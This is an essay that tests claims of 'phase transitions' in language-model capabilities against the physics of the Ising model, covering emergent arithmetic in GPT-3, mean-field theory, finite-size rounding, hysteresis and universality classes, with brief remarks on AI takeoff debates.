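# The Ising phase transition and claims of abrupt capability gains in neural networks

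## The claim that capabilities appear at a threshold

The Ising model is a simplified model of a magnet, made of many units that are each in one of two states, with lower energy when interacting units agree. Physicists have used it for about a century to explain how order spreads through a whole material once the temperature drops below a critical value, and it is the standard example of a phase transition. When language models below a certain size fail at a task and larger ones succeed, AI researchers and commentators often borrow the term and say that the ability appeared in a phase transition. Some mean only that performance rises steeply with model size, while others mean a phase transition in the physical sense, which has implications that experiments can check.

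### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These start at random values. During training, an algorithm feeds in text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the word that came next, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The loss measures how poor the predictions are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word. Programmers don't write in the rules of grammar or addition. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains in a guide that programmers specify how the network learns and find out what it can do only afterwards.

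"Scale" refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Loss follows a power law, falling as scale grows, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same fraction. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. These relationships are called scaling laws. Researchers can use them to predict a model's loss before training it, but the laws alone don't predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

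### The 2022 definition and its curves

Arithmetic is the best-known task that seemed to break the smooth pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in eight sizes in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave each size 2,000 random problems per task, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exactly correct answers. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and everything harder less than 10% of the time. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 25–26% on four-digit problems. Memorization explains little of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions.

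Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and gave them a name. An ability is emergent, on their definition, if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", from which they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near random guessing up to a critical threshold and then climbs well above it. They state outright that this kind of change is also known as a phase transition, and cite a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg. Among the thresholds that Wei and colleagues recorded are these:

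| Task | Model family | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| 4–5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Telling apart word senses (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |
| 8-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |

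These figures describe models from 2020 to 2022, and current systems add three-digit numbers without trouble, but the figures still show what evidence the claim was based on. The arithmetic case also shows how loosely the threshold was defined. Wei and colleagues place the onset of three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, a size at which Brown and colleagues measured less than 10% accuracy. Requiring a model that could actually add would have put the threshold at 175 billion. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about thirteen in both parameters and compute, and the GPT-3 family has no model between them, so we can't tell from its results whether accuracy jumped or rose steeply. The same family improved smoothly with size on most of a set of word-unscrambling tasks, so abrupt onset was not the general rule.

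The 1987 citation belongs to a different line of research, which Luu (2017) reviews in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*. The papers in that review study heuristic search and activation-spreading nets, which are networks where activity passes from node to node. They present theoretical models with parameters for general properties of the network, and simulations showed quantities diverging at particular values of those parameters. Wei and colleagues kept the term "phase transition", but their evidence consists of benchmark scores, with no model of the network and no diverging quantity.

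### Phase transitions in water and magnets

Above about 770 °C, the atomic magnets in a piece of iron point in all directions and cancel out. As the iron cools below that temperature, a net magnetization appears and grows within each small region of the metal. Magnetization is the order parameter, a measured quantity that is zero (or at a baseline) in the disordered state and departs from that value in the ordered one. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that the experimenter varies to cross the transition. Physicists call the transition continuous, or second-order, because the magnetization grows from zero without a jump. The change is still steep. The magnetization curve leaves zero almost vertically, and the susceptibility, which is the response of the magnetization to a small external magnetic field, grows without limit as the temperature approaches the threshold.

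Boiling, by contrast, is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. At atmospheric pressure and 100 °C, the density of water drops by a factor of about 1,600 in a single step. The two states can coexist at the threshold, and the system may stay in the old state after passing it, a lag physicists call hysteresis. Very clean water, for example, can stay liquid somewhat above its boiling point.

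Both kinds of transition are mathematically sharp only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of interacting units is infinite. A simulated magnet of a thousand atoms gives a rounded curve, and a larger one gives a steeper curve. An ordinary lump of iron has so many atoms that no instrument could detect the rounding. A crossover stays smooth however large the system becomes, although it can look just as steep on a single graph. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review of the idea across the sciences, lists glasses and spin ices among the systems that acquire new properties through a crossover as they cool.

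McKenzie also distinguishes discontinuity from qualitative novelty, which the AI literature tends to conflate. Liquid water and steam differ enormously in density, but water can pass from one to the other without any sudden change if the pressure is raised high enough along the way. Boiling is therefore a discontinuous change between states that do not differ in kind, and a gradual crossover can produce something qualitatively new. The 2022 definition of emergent abilities covers only absence and presence. CSET points out that it leaves out suddenness, although Wei and colleagues clearly exclude abilities that arrive gradually.

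McKenzie credits the 2022 paper with making the phase-transition metaphor concrete and rigorous. That seems too generous given his own later remarks that researchers have struggled to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities, that finding the right order parameter for a new state of matter has often taken Nobel-level insight, and that discontinuities exist only in infinite systems. Magnets and neural networks may also show different kinds of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes "knowledge-out" emergence, in systems with simple, homogeneous components, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in systems with complex structure or complex inputs. A magnet is a clear case of the first, while a network trained on a large body of human writing looks much more like the second, and some of the structure in its behaviour may come from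 the text rather than from the interaction of its units.

### Arguments about sudden progress

Steinhardt (2021) used the comparison to argue about risk before the 2022 paper appeared. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* gives melting ice as an example of a quantitative change that produces a qualitative one, and says such changes often, though not always, happen quickly at some threshold. Its evidence includes GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared over a thirtyfold increase in model size. Steinhardt infers that a capability such as hacking could arrive and enable misuse before anyone had time to respond. A thirtyfold increase is a wide range compared with the fraction of a degree over which ice melts, so the physics adds little support to this argument. His point about lead time doesn't depend on the physics. He estimates that new capabilities take between six months and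 five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to react, and that mismatch would be dangerous even if all capabilities improved smoothly.

A related dispute is about the speed of "takeoff", the transition in which AI would go from modest to overwhelming influence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects systems to get gradually better at every measurable task, including AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects progress to become very fast above some level. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes very limited progress in reconciling the two views, despite years of discussion and a long debate in late 2021.

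One response to that debate used boiling water to show that a continuous model can still have distinct phases. Heat first raises the water's temperature. At the boiling point, the temperature stays constant while the heat turns water into steam, and it rises again once the water is gone. Whether this example contains a jump depends on the horizontal axis. Density drops abruptly when plotted against temperature, but the amount of steam rises steadily when plotted against the heat supplied. AI progress has the same ambiguity because it can be plotted against compute or calendar time. If a developer goes from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters in one release, any steep gain between those sizes appears all at once, even if the underlying curve is smooth.

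A small growth model has served the same purpose. Let a stand for the quality of AI systems, h for the rate at which people improve them, and r for the strength with which AI improves itself:

da/dt = h + ra

With a = 0 at t = 0, the solution is a(t) = (h/r)(eʳᵗ − 1). At first, growth is nearly linear, with slope h. Human and machine contributions become equal at t = (ln 2)/r, and later growth is nearly exponential. People may reasonably call these two phases, but physicists would call the change between them a crossover, because the solution is smooth at every moment and the equation has no system size that could be increased to make the bend sharper.

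Forecasters also use "phase transition" for changes in the growth rate of the world economy, such as those that came with farming and industry, and ask whether AI will bring another. Extrapolating from these two past cases may be a sensible way to set a prior, but it doesn't use anything from statistical physics beyond the term.

The sceptical case about jumps starts from the history of technology. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it equals. A 2007 jump in computer chess equalled a little over five years. Jumps of more than ten years appear to be rare, and the group had verified about five. This count excludes metrics that go from zero to something for the first time, which is a problem here because an ability that is absent in small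 models and present in large ones looks just like such a case. The group replies that if the new thing mattered much, some broader measure that people already tracked would jump too.

AI Impacts also considers whether smooth technical progress could produce a sudden payoff, as when slightly better boats can reach the next island. It replies that people work in advance toward a payoff they can foresee. If guns became a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, makers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the extra cost would offset most of the sudden gain. This argument applies only when people see the threshold coming. Wei and colleagues claim that the jumps in capability are unpredictable, so the argument cannot settle whether they are right.

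The amount of advance warning also depends on whether capabilities rise continuously or jump. If they rise continuously, there will be systems "somewhere in between", as *Continuity Assumptions* puts it, perhaps weakly superhuman in one domain but still bad at planning anything catastrophic. Researchers could study those first. With a jump, there might be no such intermediate systems. CSET gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities at a certain scale, which would leave less time for countermeasures than a predictable rise would. In physics, the susceptibility climbs as a system approaches a continuous transition, which gives warning, whereas a first-order transition need not give any comparable signal. Even so, McKenzie notes that physicists have mostly found new states of matter by luck, in materials that they understand far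 better than anyone understands a language model.

### What a prediction would have to name

"Capabilities undergo phase transitions" forecasts very little as it stands. To become a prediction that could fail, it would have to supply five things.

1. An order parameter. A benchmark score has a baseline and can depart from it, but a score that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can turn steady improvement into an apparent leap, so the choice needs a defence.

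2. A control parameter, along with whatever stays fixed while it varies. "Scale" is too vague. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its earlier model Gopher and used similar training compute, and Wei and colleagues themselves suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

3. A size that can be enlarged separately from the control parameter. With a magnet, one sweeps the temperature at a fixed number of atoms, then repeats the sweep with more atoms and checks whether the curve sharpens. The scaling curves of 2022 contain a single sweep. Model scale plays both parts in them, which leaves no way to tell a transition from a crossover.

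4. The order of the transition. A first-order transition predicts a jump, competing states and hysteresis. A continuous one predicts growth from zero and a rising susceptibility.

5. The location of the threshold. This is what a forecaster most wants, and Wei and colleagues expressly decline to claim that any ability requires a specific scale. On one arithmetic benchmark GPT-3 left the baseline at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near it, possibly because of better training data and differences in architecture.

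## What the mean-field Ising model predicts

The Ising model takes its name from Ernst Ising, who studied it in the 1920s at the suggestion of his teacher, Wilhelm Lenz. It has N units, which physicists call spins, and unit i has a value sᵢ of +1 or −1. In the usual version the units sit on a grid and interact only with their nearest neighbours. The energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is a positive number. A pair that agrees contributes −J and a pair that disagrees contributes +J, so agreement lowers the energy. The second term describes an external field h, which favours +1 when h is positive and −1 when h is negative. It acts on each unit regardless of the state of the others.

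The Ising model is easier to solve when every unit connects to every other instead of only to its neighbours on a grid. *Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) traces the idea to Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss, who replaced each atomic magnet's interactions with its neighbours by an interaction with the average magnetization. Mark Kac later studied a model in which all pairs interact with the same strength, J/N, and called it the Curie-Weiss model. Dividing by N, the number of units, keeps the total energy proportional to N. Kochmański and colleagues call the infinite range of the interaction clearly unphysical. That is fair for iron, but the assumption is less strange for a neural network, where each unit in a layer often connects to every unit in the next.

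Full connection simplifies the model because the energy now depends on one number, the magnetization m, which is the average of all the sᵢ. In units where J = 1, and apart from a constant,

E = −N(m²/2 + hm)

The energy is lowest when all units agree, but very few configurations look like that. With 100 units and no field, only one configuration has every unit at +1, while about 10²⁹ have exactly half the units at +1. A configuration's probability is proportional to exp(−E/T), so at T = 1 the fully aligned configuration is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as probable as any one of the evenly split configurations. That isn't enough to offset how many of them there are. At T = 0.5 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³, which is more than enough. The critical temperature is the point, as T falls, at which the trade-off between energy and number of configurations begins to favour a nonzero m.

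### One equation for the magnetization

To find m, consider a single unit. The other units act on it like a field of strength m, so the total field on it is m + h. It therefore takes the value +1 with weight exp((m + h)/T) and −1 with weight exp(−(m + h)/T), and the average of these two values is tanh((m + h)/T). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. Since this unit is no different from the rest, its average must equal m:

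m = tanh((m + h)/T)

This is a mean-field theory, in which each unit responds to the average of all the others. That is usually an approximation, but it becomes exact for the fully connected model in the thermodynamic limit.

With h = 0, the solutions are the values of m where the line y = m meets the curve y = tanh(m/T). The curve has slope 1/T at the origin. Above T = 1, the curve starts out below the line to the right of the origin and bends further down, so the two meet only at m = 0. Below T = 1, it starts out above the line but can't rise past 1, so it must cross the line at some positive m and, by symmetry, at −m. These crossings are close to the origin just below T = 1 and move outward as the temperature falls.

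The same equation shows how the feedback works. Suppose T = 0.9 and a chance fluctuation gives m = 0.01. Each unit then responds with an average of tanh(0.01/0.9), or about 0.011, which strengthens the field on all the others. Each repetition at first multiplies m by about 1.11, and m eventually levels off at about 0.525. At T = 1.1, the same fluctuation shrinks by about 9% per step and dies out.

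Solving the equation for T gives T = m/artanh(m), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Every magnetization m between 0 and 1 therefore has a temperature at which the magnet settles there, so the magnetization doesn't jump as the temperature changes. For example, the magnet settles at m = 0.01 when T = 0.99997.

### Landau's expansion and the square root

The physicist Lev Landau found a more general way to get this result. The free energy combines energy with the number of configurations, and the system settles where it is lowest. For the Curie-Weiss model, the free energy per unit as a function of m is

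f(m) = −T ln 2 − hm + ((T − 1)/2)m² + (T/12)m⁴ + …

The energy contributes −1/2 to the coefficient of m² and the counting of configurations contributes T/2. Their sum changes sign at T = 1. Above that temperature the graph of f is a single valley with its bottom at m = 0. Below it, the centre becomes a hump with a valley on either side. Setting the slope to zero at h = 0 gives m² = 3(1 − T)/T, which close to the critical temperature becomes

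m ≈ √(3(1 − T))

Landau's method writes the free energy as a sum of the powers of the order parameter that the system's symmetry allows, with unknown coefficients, and then finds the minimum. It doesn't require a detailed model of the units. Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014), in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*, point out that this free energy is smooth and that the singularity comes from minimizing it. A smooth formula can therefore produce an order parameter that rises vertically from zero at the transition.

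The table gives exact solutions of the tanh equation, with the square-root formula alongside for comparison.

| T | m, no field | √(3(1 − T)) | m², no field | m, with h = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.097 |
| 1.01 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.305 |
| 0.99 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.030 | 0.335 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.548 | 0.276 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.958 | 1.225 | 0.917 | 0.959 |

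Cooling to 1% below the critical temperature produces 17% of the maximum magnetization, and cooling to 10% below produces more than half. The square-root formula is accurate to within about 4% over that range, but at T = 0.5 it gives an impossible value above 1. Someone who measured only at T = 1.1, 1 and 0.9 would get 0, 0 and 0.53 and might well report a jump. More readings between 1 and 0.9 would show that the rise is continuous.

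Above the critical temperature, T = 1, the susceptibility is 1/(T − 1), which equals 1 at T = 2 and 100 at T = 1.01. Just below the critical temperature it is about 1/(2(1 − T)), so it diverges as T approaches 1 from either side.

### Why some scores show a kink

Many measurable quantities depend on m² rather than m. The states with magnetization +m and −m are mirror images, so a score that doesn't distinguish between them can contain only even powers of m, usually starting with m². For example, two randomly chosen units in a large system agree with probability (1 + m²)/2. As the temperature falls, this probability stays at 50% until T = 1, then rises to 51.5% at T = 0.99 and 64% at T = 0.9.

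Squaring m removes the square root, so m² is about 3(1 − T) just below the critical temperature. The score is therefore flat above that temperature and close to a sloping straight line just below it. Its graph has a corner where the graph of m starts vertically. Kochmański and colleagues find the same corner in the energy, which is −m²/2 per unit at zero field, and a jump of 3/2 in the heat capacity, which is the slope of the energy. A score that depended on m⁴ would have no corner, because it would start to rise as 9(1 − T)². The same transition can thus look very steep, kinked or gentle, depending on the score, but the score does not jump in any of these cases.

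### How a field rounds the onset

The last column of the table shows the effect of a weak field. With h = 0.01, the magnetization is already 0.274 at T = 1.01, and it changes smoothly through T = 1. At T = 1 the m² term in Landau's expansion is zero, so only the m⁴ term resists the field, and m is approximately the cube root of 3h. For h = 0.01 this gives 0.311, close to the exact 0.305. The cube root makes the magnet very sensitive to weak fields at this temperature, so a field a thousand times weaker still produces a tenth of the magnetization.

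Kochmański and colleagues write that in any field, however weak, "the critical point ceases to exist". The magnetization is never zero, so no temperature separates an ordered state from a disordered one. Balancing the terms of Landau's expansion shows that a field of strength h smooths the transition over a temperature range of order h to the power 2/3. That is about 0.05 for h = 0.01 and about 0.0005 for h = 0.00001.

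In a network, a bias acts like a field. It is an adjustable number that pushes a unit towards one value whatever its inputs are, and training on data that favour one value will usually produce one. The clearest case is the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with an Ising-like energy in which "visible" units hold the data and "hidden" units learn its patterns. *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) trained such a machine on configurations of a magnetic material in a phase with a preferred orientation. The visible units' biases consistently had the same sign, so together they acted as a field on the whole system, while the hidden units' biases tended to have the opposite sign. When the data favour neither orientation, no such push is needed, and *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) finds a continuous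 transition of the mean-field type during training.

A modest imbalance in the data can correspond to a strong field. If 60% of examples have the value +1 and the rest have −1, the average value is 0.2, and a unit that relies on its bias alone needs h/T of about 0.2 to match it. Near T = 1, a field of that size would spread the onset over roughly a third of the temperature range from 0 to 1.

This matters only if the bias pushes in the direction of the order parameter. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring units point in opposite directions, and Hohenberg and Krekhov note that the relevant field alternates between the two sub-lattices in the same way. A weak uniform field doesn't favour either alternating pattern, so it needn't round that transition. Similarly, a network that has learned that "yes" is the more common answer has moved away from 50% accuracy, but it hasn't necessarily been pushed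 towards learning to add. We therefore need to know the order parameter to decide whether unbalanced data would blur a supposed transition.

### How finite size rounds the onset

A finite number of units also blurs the transition. With N units and no field, the probability of finding magnetization m is roughly proportional to exp(−Nf(m)/T). Well above T = 1 the m² term dominates, and the typical size of m is of order N to the power −1/2, as it would be for N tossed coins. At T = 1 that term vanishes, leaving exp(−Nm⁴/12), so fluctuations are much larger, of order N to the power −1/4. *When does propagation of chaos in the critical Curie-Weiss model stop?* (Gantert, Löwe and Schnappinger, 2026) starts from this classical result, which implies that the average of |m| at T = 1 is about 0.16 for a thousand units and 0.03 for a million.

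The transition is blurred at temperatures where the m² term is too weak to matter. Since m is of order N^(−1/4) there, T − 1 must be of order N^(−1/2), or about 0.03 for a thousand units and 0.001 for a million. If we write T = 1 + s/√N and x = mN^(1/4), the distribution of x in this range is proportional to exp(−sx²/2 − x⁴/12). As s goes from positive to negative, the single peak at zero gradually splits into two.

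This is the basis of finite-size scaling, which tests how a change sharpens as the system grows. Michta, Park and Slade (2023) summarize the general picture in *Boundary conditions and universal finite-size scaling for the hierarchical |φ|⁴ model*. A finite system has a critical window instead of a critical point. The window narrows as a power of the system's volume, and the curves inside it have a universal shape. They also show that, in their model above four dimensions, changing how the system's edges are treated shifts the window by more than its own width. A researcher who compares systems of different sizes therefore has to allow for the threshold shifting as well as sharpening.

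Having few units and applying a field both round the onset, and the effects look alike on a single graph, but adding units distinguishes them. Without a field, the onset keeps getting sharper as units are added, and the susceptibility at T = 1 grows as √N. With h = 0.01, adding units makes almost no difference beyond about 500, where the finite-size window becomes narrower than 0.05. A magnet heated or cooled in a field therefore undergoes a crossover instead of a true transition, even though its units and interactions are the same.

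Gantert and colleagues show that, at the critical temperature, a group of far fewer than √N units in a system of N units is statistically almost indistinguishable from independent coin tosses. Collective behaviour begins to show in groups of about √N units, or a thousand units in a system of a million. Measurements on a few units could therefore miss a transition that the average over the whole system would reveal.

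### What produces a jump

The magnetization does jump if one varies the field instead of the temperature. Below T = 1 the free energy has two valleys, and the sign of the field h determines which is deeper. So at T = 0.9 the equilibrium magnetization switches from m = 0.525 to m = −0.525 as h passes from slightly positive to slightly negative, which is a first-order transition.

In practice the magnet switches late, because the old valley remains after the field reverses, though it is now the higher of the two. Kochmański and colleagues calculate the limiting field at which the old valley disappears. Near T = 1 this field is about (2/3)(1 − T)^(3/2) in the units used here, and at T = 0.9 its exact value is 0.0215. If the field falls slowly from a positive value, m can shrink to about 0.32 before the magnet drops into the other valley, where m = −0.59. When the field rises again, the magnet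 switches back at h = +0.0215. The state at zero field therefore depends on the magnet's history, an effect called hysteresis.

A large magnet can take a very long time to leave a state in which m opposes the field. Kochmański and colleagues say at one point that such solutions should be omitted because they aren't stable, which is right for equilibrium. Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, study a simulated magnet in zero field that updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. They measure how many updates it takes for the magnet's state to become nearly independent of its starting state. Above the critical temperature, this number grows only slightly faster than N. Below it, with 1/T = 1 + δ and δ small, it grows roughly as (N/δ)exp(3δ²N/4). The exponent is N times the height of the hump between the valleys in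 Landau's expansion. For δ = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 1,800 for a thousand units and 4 × 10³² for ten thousand. Ding and colleagues also cite a result that identifies the hump as the cause, since at a fixed temperature below critical the slowness disappears if one confines the magnet to non-negative m.

The same thing can happen in a network with a bias. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) illustrates this with the Curie-Weiss model at 1/T = 1.15. A state with negative magnetization persists under a small positive bias and disappears under a larger one, and the lowest point of the free energy jumps as the bias changes sign. According to the paper, following the path that the weights took during learning leads through continuous transitions, while changing the temperature of the trained machine tends to produce discontinuous ones. Whether a transition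 is continuous therefore depends on which parameter is changed as well as on the system.

A cubic term in Landau's expansion can produce a jump without any change of field. Suppose

f(m) = (a/2)m² − (c/3)m³ + (b/4)m⁴

with b and c positive, and let a fall as the system cools. Such a term could come from units that interact in groups of three, since the product of three values changes sign when all the units flip. While a is large, there is one valley, at m = 0. At a = c²/(4b) a second one appears at a positive m, some distance away. *The electric field gradient tensor as a symmetry-adapted order parameter* (2026) works out that the two are equally deep at a = 2c²/(9b), when the second is at m = 2c/(3b). With b = c = 1, the new valley appears at a = 0.25 and becomes the deeper one at a = 0.222, where the equilibrium value of m jumps from 0 to 0.667. The valley at zero lasts until a = 0, so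 both states can persist anywhere between 0 and 0.25. Hohenberg and Krekhov give freezing as an example, and warn that the expansion is reliable only when the jump is small.

The third route needs no odd powers. If the m⁴ coefficient is negative, a positive m⁶ term has to keep the free energy from falling without limit:

f(m) = (a/2)m² − (b/4)m⁴ + (c/6)m⁶

Valleys now appear on both sides of zero while the central one still exists, as *Quantum criticality of the ferromagnetic Dicke-Ising model* (2026) describes for a system of this kind. With b = c = 1, the outer valleys become the deepest at a = 0.1875, and m jumps from 0 to ±0.87. Interactions among groups of four spins can have this effect. They add −(K/4)m⁴ to the Curie-Weiss energy, which changes the coefficient of m⁴ to T/12 − K/4. Near T = 1, this coefficient is negative if K exceeds 1/3. When it is exactly zero, the system is at a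 tricritical point, where the order parameter grows continuously but as a fourth root, which is steeper than the Ising onset.

Physicists don't always state these rules carefully. *Correlations and Work Statistics in Critical Quantum Systems* (2022) says that the absence of cubic terms is sufficient for a continuous transition, but a negative m⁴ term can make the transition first-order even without a cubic term. *Phase transitions in quantum chromodynamics* cautions that a cubic term does not guarantee a first-order transition. Landau's expansion ignores local fluctuations, which change the outcome in some systems.

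In the standard Ising model at zero field, magnetization grows continuously from zero as the magnet cools through T = 1. Flipping every unit leaves the energy unchanged, which rules out the cubic term, and the m⁴ coefficient, T/12, is positive. The ordinary Ising transition would therefore be the wrong model for a capability that really did jump. Modeling such a jump would require a reason to expect a reversed field or a different free energy. Some networks do have the cubic or negative quartic terms that would produce such a free energy.

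## What universality covers and where mean-field theory fails

Measurements disagreed with mean-field theory's square-root onset long before anyone could explain why. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, traces the discrepancy back to the work of Johannes van der Waals, whose nineteenth-century theory of fluids is essentially a mean-field theory. His theory predicts that the density difference between a liquid and its vapour shrinks as the square root of Tc − T, where Tc is the critical temperature at which the two become indistinguishable. Van der Waals knew that the data fitted a power of about one third instead. Hardly anyone pursued the discrepancy then, because no theory gave a power other than one half.

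These powers are called critical exponents. In the table, t is the absolute difference between the temperature and Tc, divided by Tc. The correlation length is the typical distance over which the fluctuations of two units are related, and it diverges at a continuous transition.

| Exponent | What it describes | Ising, two dimensions | Ising, three dimensions | Mean-field theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
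| α | heat capacity, t^(−α) | 0 (logarithm) | 0.110 | 0 (jump) |
| β | magnetization below Tc, t^β | 1/8 | 0.326 | 1/2 |
| γ | susceptibility, t^(−γ) | 7/4 | 1.237 | 1 |
| ν | correlation length, t^(−ν) | 1 | 0.630 | 1/2 |
| δ | magnetization at Tc in a field, h^(1/δ) | 15 | 4.79 | 3 |

The mean-field values of α, β, γ and δ follow from the Curie-Weiss solution. Kadanoff gets ν by adding a term for magnetization that varies from place to place. With this term, a small local disturbance above Tc dies away over a distance of about 1/√(zt), where z is the number of neighbours, so ν is 1/2.

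Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model on a square lattice in the 1940s. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (Duminil-Copin, 2022) gives Onsager's formula for the magnetization as m = (1 − sinh(2/T)^(−4))^(1/8), in units where J = 1. Nobody has solved the three-dimensional model exactly. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) uses consistency conditions on the model's correlations to calculate ν as 0.62997097, with an uncertainty of about 0.0000001. It also calculates an exponent for how correlations fade with distance at Tc.

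The remaining values come from scaling relations, which Kenna and Berche (2024), in *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension*, set out for a system in d dimensions:

dν = 2 − α, 2β + γ = 2 − α, β(δ − 1) = γ

The mean-field exponents satisfy the last two in any dimension, but they satisfy the first only if d = 4.

These differences strongly affect how abrupt the onset looks. At 1% below its critical temperature, the fully connected magnet has 17% of its maximum magnetization, while Onsager's formula gives 69% for the square lattice.

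### Average, rescale, repeat

In 1966 Kadanoff proposed an argument for why these exponents exist and why different materials share them. It starts with a large Ising magnet slightly away from Tc, whose lattice we divide into blocks b units wide. We replace each block with a single unit that points the way most of the block's units do. The new units are b times farther apart, so we shrink the lattice by a factor of b to restore the original spacing. The result resembles an Ising magnet at a different temperature and in a different field, and we can repeat these steps on it.

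*Fifty years of Wilsonian renormalization and counting* (2023) assumes that one round changes the distance t to t·b^y and the field h to h·b^w, with y and w both positive. On the square lattice y = 1, so blocks two units wide double t each time. A magnet 0.1% above Tc therefore has t of about 1 after ten rounds, far into the disordered state, where units hardly influence any others beyond their neighbours. Each remaining unit stands for a block 1,024 original units wide, so the original correlation length must have been roughly a thousand spacings. In general, the correlation length grows as t^(−1/y), so ν = 1/y.

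A block contains b^d units, so its free energy is b^d times the free energy per unit. The magnetization m is the rate at which the free energy changes with the field, so each round multiplies m by b^(d − w). When t has grown to about 1, m has too, which gives β = (d − w)/y. For the square lattice, w = 15/8, so β = 1/8. The values of y and w determine all five exponents.

Kadanoff's picture assumed that a block acts like a single two-state unit and interacts only with its nearest neighbours, even though a block of just nine units has 512 configurations. *Rethinking Renormalization for Quantum Phase Transitions* recounts that Kenneth Wilson called the picture "absurd" in 1971 and then built on it. Unlike Kadanoff's picture, Wilson's version, the renormalization group, made it possible to calculate the exponents.

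Universality follows if different magnets approach the same fixed point, a state that further rounds of blocking leave unchanged. Differences between materials, such as their lattices or weak interactions between second neighbours, shrink with every round, while t and h grow. The exponents depend only on how fast t and h grow near the fixed point, so the materials share them. According to Duminil-Copin, the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the units' possible states and how quickly interactions weaken with distance still matter. Magnets with a single preferred axis and water at its critical point have all three in common, so both have the three-dimensional Ising exponents. The value of β, 0.326, also accounts for the one third in van der Waals's data.

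The argument for universality depends on a correlation length that grows without limit. At an ordinary first-order transition, the correlation length stays finite, so microscopic details still affect the system's behavior. If a capability jumped discontinuously, it would generally have no critical exponents to share with other systems.

### The threshold is not universal

Blocking removes microscopic detail, but the critical temperature depends on that detail. The hexagonal, square and triangular lattices have the same two-dimensional Ising exponents, yet their critical temperatures are 1.52, 2.27 and 3.64 in units of J. Mean-field theory sets Tc equal to J times the number of neighbours, which gives 3, 4 and 6. This ranks the lattices correctly but overestimates the square lattice's critical temperature by 76%. Duminil-Copin gives critical temperatures for real magnets from slightly over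 100 °C for certain alloys to about 770 °C for iron.

The same separation appears in neural networks. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Tamai, Okubo and colleagues fed pairs of different inputs into deep networks with random, untrained weights. Their control parameter was the spread of the weights, and their order parameter was one minus the correlation between the two signals. The signals become identical as they pass through more layers if the spread is below a critical value, and stay different if it is above.

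In very wide, fully connected networks, this order parameter grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so β is 1, compared with 1/2 for the mean-field Ising model. The transition belongs to the mean-field class of absorbing transitions, which occur in systems with a state they can enter but never leave. A network can thus have a continuous phase transition that isn't of the Ising type. Tamai and colleagues compared several activation functions, the formulas that turn a unit's total input into its output. After rescaling, the results for tanh, erf and similar functions fell on one curve, although at the same bias setting the threshold was 1.396 for tanh and 1.234 for erf. ReLU-type functions, which are common in practice, have different exponents, so changing the activation function can also change the universality class.

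If two families of language models learned addition through transitions in the same universality class, their shared exponents would describe how steeply their order parameters rose just past the threshold. The exponents would not determine whether that threshold was at ten billion or two hundred billion model parameters. Training data and architecture could shift the threshold without changing the exponents. This is consistent with the earlier observation that PaLM passed some tasks at a smaller size than GPT-3.

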